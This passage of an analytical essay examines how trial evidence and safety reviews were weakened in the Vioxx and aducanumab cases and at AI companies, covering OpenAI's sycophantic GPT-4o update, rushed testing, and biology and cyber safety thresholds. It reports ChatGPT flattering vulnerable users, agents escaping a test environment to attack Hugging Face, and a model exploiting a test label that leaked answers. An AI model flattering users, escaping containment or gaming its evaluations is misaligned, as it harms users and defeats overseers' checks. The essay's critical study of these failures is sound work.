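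All three missing heart attacks were in this larger group of patients. Adding them raised the relative risk from 2.25 to 3, although the difference was still just short of statistical significance. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the journal's public warning about the article, said that the omission had led to a misleading conclusion about the two groups of patients.

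The journal's editors had learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed that they had happened too late for the authors to include. In November 2005, a memo obtained by subpoena in a Vioxx lawsuit showed that at least two of the authors knew about the heart attacks by July 5, 2000, at least two weeks before the first revision was submitted and four and a half months before publication. A computer disk also showed that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000.

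Merck replied that the three heart attacks did not belong in the primary analysis because they occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. A fixed cut-off normally stops researchers from ending the count when the results look best. But the published stomach results covered about 2,700 patient-years of treatment for each drug, judging by the event rates, while the heart attack figures covered only about 2,300. The article had therefore counted the drug's main benefit for longer than its most worrying possible harm. The authors could have kept to the cut-off and still mentioned the later heart attacks in a sentence.

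Merck gave doctors a more confident message than VIGOR could support. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) described a campaign of journal articles and medical education meetings claiming that Vioxx did not harm the heart and that naproxen protected it. Documents from the litigation also led to questions about a second Merck trial, ADVANTAGE. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the published article omitted some participants' deaths, including a woman's death that people inside Merck had debated. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft, and added, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

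The FDA also had the VIGOR data. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the agency prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001 but only required Merck to add precautions to the label, although scientists had urged it to demand another safety trial.

A trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps ended the argument. The board monitoring the trial recommended stopping it because of a significant increase in cardiovascular problems, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). Patients on Vioxx had about twice the risk of a heart attack, even though they took half the VIGOR dose (*Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*). The comparison group took a placebo instead of naproxen, so naproxen could not explain the difference.

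Merck may still have been partly right about VIGOR. Some protection from naproxen could explain why the risk with Vioxx was twofold against placebo but fivefold against naproxen, though chance or the higher dose in VIGOR could also explain the gap. In 2000, Merck could fairly have said that nobody knew whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, but it had no good evidence that Vioxx did not cause them.

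### Aducanumab

Biogen designed aducanumab to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 it began Study 301 and Study 302, two large trials with the same design, in patients with mild symptoms. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, where a higher score is worse.

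In December 2018, with data from about half the patients, the trials met the criteria for futility, meaning they were unlikely to succeed if continued. Biogen stopped them in March 2019. By then it had three more months of data, which changed the result of Study 302. Patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference of 22 percent. In Study 301, patients on the high dose had declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives 95 percent confidence intervals of −0.69 to −0.09 for Study 302 and −0.26 to 0.33 for Study 301.

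The precision-weighted average of the two trials is a benefit of about 0.18 points, which is not statistically significant. If the drug had the same true effect in both trials, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between their results about one time in 20. Biogen and the FDA therefore had some reason to look for an explanation, but chance was a serious possibility.

The futility analysis had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials, but the FDA's neurologists argued that this assumption had failed. They attributed the difference between the trials mainly to dosing. Partway through, Biogen had let patients with a gene that increases the risk of side effects take the full high dose. Study 301 had already enrolled more of its patients by then, so the change affected fewer of them. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 22 percent of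 patients in Study 301 reached full dosing, compared with 29 percent in Study 302. Patients in Study 301 who took enough full doses seemed to do about as well as similar patients in Study 302. The neurologists also pointed to a few patients on the high dose in Study 301 whose disease had progressed unusually fast.

The FDA's statisticians disputed this explanation, according to minutes in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' collection of FDA documents. If dose was the key, patients without the gene should have done best, because they could take the full dose from the beginning, but they generally did worse than patients with the gene. Among patients who enrolled in Study 302 after the change, the low dose appeared to work better than the high one. Removing three of the four fastest-declining patients from Study 301 did not change its result.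 The statisticians also noted that the placebo group in Study 302 had declined faster after the change, which might have made the drug look better.

### How the FDA approved it

At a conference two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together. They listed five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work and that Biogen needed to run another trial. By October, the FDA's neurologists had told Biogen that the evidence pointed to full approval.

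The statisticians had helped decide whether stopping early had made the data unusable, but the neurologists did not invite them to the working group's later meetings on why Study 301 had failed. At a meeting in September 2019, the main statistical reviewer told colleagues that the evidence was insufficient, but the neurology team reviewing the drug was not there. The head of the Office of New Drugs learned of the dispute only about a year later, when papers were due for a meeting of outside advisers.

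The FDA and Biogen jointly wrote the main briefing document for those advisers. The document called Study 302 "highly persuasive", according to MM+M, a medical marketing publication. The statistical review was in an appendix that began on page 246.

The FDA's advisers met on November 6, 2020, and were not persuaded. One voted that Study 302 alone was strong evidence that the drug worked, eight voted no, and two were uncertain. None voted that a small early trial supported the drug, seven voted no, and four were uncertain. Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer’s disease* (2020) reported both votes. Five advisers saw strong evidence of the drug's biological effect, and six were uncertain. Ten voted against accepting Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of the other data, and one was uncertain. The FDA usually follows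 its advisers but does not have to.

An internal FDA council then considered the drug in March and April 2021. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended a third trial. One warned that if the drug did not work, approval could lead millions of people to take it without benefit, or to suffer side effects such as swelling or bleeding in the brain. But one senior official suggested accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for a benefit patients would notice. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

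The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval on June 7, 2021, because the drug removed amyloid. The head of the agency's statistics office dissented. The previous November, the FDA's Dunn had told the outside advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. The FDA's guidance at the time also stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that removing amyloid would predict a benefit. After the drug failed to meet one standard, the FDA approved it under another that the advisers had never discussed, without asking them to reconsider. Three of the advisers resigned.

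*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in the year before Biogen applied for approval. The FDA had no complete record of them. In one draft of the joint briefing document, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the FDA had written and move it to Biogen's section. The investigators also found that the FDA had switched to accelerated approval after only three weeks of review, and had approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease although Biogen had tested it only in people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

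Biogen stood by its conduct, and the FDA's internal review had found the contacts appropriate, although it criticized the joint document. "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies," the FDA said in a statement reported by Fortune (2022). The FDA could also defend the change of standard. Dunn (2021) explained in a memo to the advisers' chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases where the benefit remains uncertain. People with Alzheimer's had few treatments, and many were willing to accept some risk.

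Supporters also questioned the statisticians' work. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* argues that the statistical review made several important errors, but also that the neurologists played down Study 301 too much. Later evidence gave some support to the FDA's reliance on amyloid. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline in a new trial by 0.45 points on the same scale, close to the Study 302 result. But Roche's gantenerumab, which also targets amyloid, failed in two trials in 2022, so an effect on amyloid does not guarantee a benefit. The lecanemab result also can't show whether aducanumab works.

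Biogen had hoped for aducanumab sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. Several large hospitals refused to offer it, and Medicare, the US health program for older people, agreed to pay for it only in approved studies. European and Japanese regulators declined to approve it. In February 2024 Biogen said it would take the drug off the market for financial reasons and end its trials, according to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020, updated March 2024).

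### Reanalysis or rescue

Reanalyzing a failed trial can be legitimate, since a futility forecast can be wrong. The new analysis deserves more trust if it follows a plan fixed before the analysts saw the results. The new result for Study 302 met this standard fairly well. It used the original primary endpoint and only data from before the announcement that the trials had failed, and an FDA audit found no sign that Biogen had mishandled the data. The explanations for Study 301 came after the results were known, and some of them compared non-randomized groups of patients. The statisticians pointed out that under the original plan, formal testing of Study 302's secondary outcomes should have stopped once the low dose failed.

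An explanation found after the fact can still be correct, and a new trial can test it. A useless drug has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive across 20 subgroups, but only a 5 percent chance of producing another in the same subgroup in a new trial. If low doses explained Study 301's result, patients who took the full dose from the start of a third trial should have benefited. Most of the FDA council wanted that trial before approval. The FDA instead approved the drug and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete one, but Biogen abandoned the drug before then. A placebo trial could have tested Merck's naproxen explanation years before a study of colon polyps provided the answer.

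Who does the analysis also matters. When the FDA agreed to work with Biogen in June 2019, Dunn already thought that Study 302 might be "a home run", although the analyses needed to interpret the two trials had not yet begun. The valve experiment showed that an early opinion like this can affect how people read later evidence. The people most skeptical of the reanalysis then had little part in it. The FDA's internal review later recommended writing joint briefing documents with a company only when the agency's own reviewers agree about the data.

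## How user metrics and launch dates outweighed test results at AI companies

When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025, it had not chosen a personality measure that would decide whether the update was acceptable. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. Before a drug trial begins, by contrast, the company has to choose the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked.

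### The checks on the April 2025 update

OpenAI's ChatGPT update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and a new "reward signal" based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers, such as on whether they are correct and safe, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right.

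Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Many of the scores came from offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts in subjects such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy.

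The safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, although they also covered risky questions about subjects such as suicide and health. ChatGPT can flatter people who have no bad intent, so these tests were unlikely to catch the flattery. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

The company then ran A/B tests, comparing how often users clicked thumbs-up, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used each version. A version that employees called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

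HH did worse with the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack without naming it in the formal review.

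### Why the favorable numbers won

OpenAI describes its decision as whether to "withhold deploying this update" because of testers' subjective impressions, when the other results were positive. In that framing, the launch would go ahead unless someone could justify stopping it. The testers could not justify that with a feeling that something was slightly off, much as engineers at Thiokol could not prove that a cold launch would fail.

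In the essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert finds OpenAI's release decision understandable. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and when they have so many, they can easily assume the scores cover everything important. Models that feel strange are also common, and the cause is hard to identify. A company that held back every such model might release very few.

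The hundreds of good scores provided much less evidence about flattery than their number suggests. Math scores don't measure flattery, and the A/B test may even have favored it, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more approval from users and the test measured approval. Suppose that a more helpful version wins such a test 60 percent of the time and a more flattering one wins 90 percent. With those numbers, a win multiplies the odds that the version is flattering rather than helpful by 1.5, so the good result should have made the testers' warning more worrying.

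The case for launching immediately was also weak. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have sacrificed little. If the possible harm is five times the benefit, as in the earlier examples, and a week's delay would lose 2 percent of the benefit but allow a repair, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4 percent. Another week of work could therefore be worthwhile even if the testers were probably wrong.

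The number of people returning each day was a poor measure of whether ChatGPT was good for them. In the fall of 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Still, a rise in daily use could mean that ChatGPT had become more useful or that vulnerable people had become more dependent on it. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

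Some critics think OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees, and reports that people who train chatbots' behavior at leading companies are not trying to increase retention. But this process can produce flattery without anyone intending it, because training rewards approval and the people choosing among versions favor the one users return to most.

### Why OpenAI had no sycophancy test

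Sycophancy was a known risk. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch reviews.

In 2020, OpenAI employees learned that users of Replika, an AI companion app built with the company's technology, were becoming emotionally dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI had these warnings, but it says it had not fully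 recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

Those findings concerned another company's app, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. OpenAI also barred developers in 2021 from using its technology for adult content. That rule applied to outside developers, so it did not ensure that OpenAI would test its own chatbot for similar problems in 2025.

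### After the launch

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained about the model's absurd praise. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more alarming exchange, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT responded that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

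By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company caught the problem quickly because users encountered behavior it had not tested for.

GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored as the default for hundreds of millions of people, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

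OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

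GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less flattering and better at recognizing mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI had made a model's behavior a reason to stop a launch, but it was still under pressure to increase the measure that had favored HH.

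### An override or a missing test?

Going by OpenAI's account, the April launch seems to have gone ahead mostly because a test was missing. Testers had a vague concern, and the company had no sycophancy score that could have confirmed it. Going by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, it looks more like OpenAI overrode the responsible team, which had identified the fault and named it correctly.

OpenAI acknowledges that it knew of the testers' concern and decided to launch anyway. The warning was weak because no test showed the people who made the decision how often the model flattered users or how much worse it was than the previous version. It is also unclear whether they knew about the Slack channel, and Georgetown Law listed who had authorized the launch among the questions still open.

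A sycophancy test might not have stopped HH by itself. OpenAI might only have tracked the result, as it did its scores for hallucination and deception. Someone would also have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much. In 2026, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. A company can use such figures to compare models, but it still has to choose which score should stop a release.

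The return to GG is a clearer example of accepting a known fault. By then OpenAI knew that recent updates had been too flattering, but it kept one of them for its other strengths. Going back to GG was still better than keeping HH, and users would have lost something if OpenAI had gone back further. But the company was again weighing math and coding scores against a harm it had barely begun to measure.

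### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o's first release, in May 2024, shows how a launch date can limit what testers can find. According to a July 2024 Washington Post report, the launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet that date, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

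OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but this was not the best way to do them.

The team had prepared for the short schedule. It rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

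The fallback plan sensibly made a bad result easier to act on, because OpenAI could switch to an earlier version of the model and still meet the launch date. It would have helped only if the fault was new to the later version and the testers found it within the week. The testers also had to warn the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results, which limits the usefulness of even a thorough test.

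The episode is not evidence that OpenAI overrode a negative result, because nobody has shown that the tests that week produced one, and employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. But a rushed test may miss a fault, and a quick pass looks the same on a scorecard as a careful one. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. According to Georgetown Law, however, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing.

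Later lawsuits make stronger claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025, following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to the day before a Google event and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegations in similar words, so it adds little independent support.

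The Raines' complaint also cites test scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on a self-harm test that asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent on a newer test with longer conversations. The newer test may also have been harder in other ways. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, which a test of single questions cannot detect.

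OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In a separate statement, it said the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats. The HH update cannot have contributed to his death, because he died two weeks before its release.

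### Skipped reviews and the lawsuits of 2026

A company can also avoid a bad result by releasing a product before the review is complete. According to the Florida Attorney General, Altman assured OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, but the board found that the panel had not approved some of them. Altman also failed to mention a product release that had not completed a required safety review. This was probably the early deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the reasons the board briefly fired Altman in 2023.

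Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in Musk's lawsuit. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Murati now runs a rival company, but she was speaking under oath. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what happened in the safety reviews.

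In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing and used sycophancy to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits may bring out internal records that show who knew what before each launch.

California's case, filed in November, concerns a decision to continue testing rather than to release a product. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80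 times during tests. A review just before launch is too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing.

### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run many A/B tests have a partial solution to the problem OpenAI faced in April 2025. They choose one or more measures that a new version should improve, and guardrail metrics that it must not make unacceptably worse. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, explains that rare but damaging failures may justify blocking a launch even when average quality improves.

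Average happiness can rise even when a product severely harms some users. Suppose a new chatbot makes 9,990 of 10,000 users happier by one point each, but draws the other ten into delusions that lower their happiness by 500 points each. The average still rises by about half a point. If a guardrail allows at most five such cases per 10,000 users, the chatbot would fail it regardless of the small benefits to everyone else.

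However, an A/B test can miss a rare harm even when it detects a small rise in usage. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 people tried each version and the new one doubled that rate, about 14 of its users would show such signs, compared with 7 for the old one. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. By contrast, if the share of users returning daily rose from 50 to 52 percent, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200.

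OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million in April 2025. With that many users, doubling the rate of a problem that affected 0.07% of them would have affected another 350,000 people. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time, so a larger A/B test alone would not have helped.

Chou and colleagues describe several ways to fill this gap. In a shadow evaluation, a company runs the old and new models on the same messages from real users but shows people only the old model's answers. Reviewers could then compare how both models respond to thousands of troubled users. This would reveal flattery, but not how people react to it over several weeks. To study that, a company can keep some users on the old version after launch and compare them with users of the new one. Screenshots, user reports and human review can also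 reveal failures that don't show up in averages.

Chou and colleagues also argue that each measure should have a clear role in decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had no such role in April 2025. They could report that a model felt wrong, but no rule determined what would happen next, so OpenAI weighed their concerns against all the favorable numbers. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to delay a launch until someone had investigated such a report, the testers would not have needed to prove that the model was harmful.

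Chou and colleagues disagreed about how to manage the growing number of measures. Some focused on how strongly each measure was connected to the organization's main goals, such as long-term user retention and revenue. That could recreate the original problem, because users were more likely to return to the flattering version of ChatGPT. A company that judged its measures by how well they predicted retention might therefore treat a high sycophancy score as a good result.

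## How AI companies' own safety thresholds give way

A safety framework requires certain safeguards before the release of a model that crosses a threshold, so some test results should have the definite role that OpenAI's expert testers lacked in April 2025. One example is OpenAI's assessment of biological risk from GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

### From test to release

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers models that could help a novice create a known biological threat. Its staff think a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing, so they test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, gives Astra's scores on four of these tests and compares each with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform.

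| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra, counting refusals as wrong | Astra, counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still know the answers. With refusals counted this way, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High.

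The rating meant Astra needed safeguards before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, added monitors that scan conversations and block harmful answers, and relied on bans to deter users who kept trying. In one test of these protections, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 94.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group considered an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

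A High rating therefore does not block a release by itself. It blocks one only if the company's leaders find the safeguards inadequate.

### When the tests stop giving answers

A test is saturated when models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. That maximum can be well below 100 percent if some questions are flawed. OpenAI suspects that its tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are saturated, and is considering retiring both. Without those tests, Astra would be above one threshold and below the other, and staff would have to rely more on other evidence, such as red teaming and earlier laboratory studies.

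The result can also depend on how unanswered questions are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit knowledge questions correctly and refused or avoided another 16. It falls well short of the threshold if those 16 count as wrong, and exceeds it if they count as right. The thresholds are also rough. OpenAI based its threshold for unpublished protocols on 12 experts, so it is about the score of the third-best person.

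In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to identify High models, because newer models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100 percent on a harder public test, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, since Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

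A company can get rid of a bad result by replacing the test. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the "Critical" level in biology, which covers help with novel threats, and wrote that it was difficult to set thresholds for the new ones. But it had begun replacing them before it tested Astra, and it published the old results too. Astra had scored 0 percent on one retired test, against a threshold of 30 percent, and 11 percent on the other, against a threshold of 90 percent, so the replacement did not remove a bad result. One of the old tests was also faulty, because some versions of the model had found a label in the test's software that revealed how many answers were correct.

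Anthropic has had similar trouble. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon but, "with some uncertainty", could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already said that this second judgment was much less clear than in the past when it assessed the previous model, Mythos 5.

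Anthropic also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate people. The score was in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but OpenAI had counted biology scores on possibly saturated tests as evidence that Astra was dangerous. A company can use saturation to justify either decision unless it has decided in advance how to treat a high score on a saturated test.

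Anthropic has made judgment a more explicit part of its policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on its overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from that model remained low, but it had to make judgment calls because the model had saturated many tests. In September 2026, after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It is hard to tell from these labels how much worse the evidence would have to get before the company withheld a model.

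Outsiders can dispute these judgments but have no agreed score to cite. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card that Anthropic published in November and titled one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2."

### How much protection is enough

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a model that reaches its High capability threshold if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyzes AI companies' safety policies, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this is not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. A manager who accepts safeguards that stop 90 percent of attacks and one who insists on 99.99 percent can both claim to follow the framework.

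Stein-Perlman also noted that OpenAI had left out the details of its capability tests and had not worked out how to protect a Critical model. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to write much of the standard in August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial new requirements, including stronger isolation for research systems and monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On September 1, after some delay, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards sufficiently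 minimized the risk. They may well have done so, but OpenAI had decided what was sufficient while preparing that same model for release. Executives in the valve experiments often persisted even when they had written their own stopping rules at launch.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's safety framework and therefore California's AI safety law.

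According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that a High cybersecurity rating alone required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

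The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework existed long before the dispute over the launch. Stein-Perlman's 2025 summary of the framework said that High cyber models in large-scale use inside the company ["probably"] required misalignment safeguards. That reading is close to the Midas Project's, but the hedge shows that Stein-Perlman had noticed the uncertainty. OpenAI could have amended the text in the months that followed. Instead, when it released the model, it published its own interpretation, which allowed the launch.

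Even under OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide how much autonomy was too much. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks" and that users could steer it much like a colleague. A model that works for hours on code under a user's direction may still lack the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind. But the company that writes a safety framework is usually also the first to interpret it. Courts, by contrast, often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it.

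### Rewriting OpenAI's framework

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release the model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version replaced this scale with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) emphasized that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

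That change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rule also let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced the risk to medium. But staff previously had to rate the model with safeguards on the same scale as the model without them. Now they decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, which gives them more discretion. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and planned to address it through its terms of service and by monitoring for misuse. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance for its staff, and that safety would increasingly depend on safeguards in real use.

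The same revision added a clause that allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

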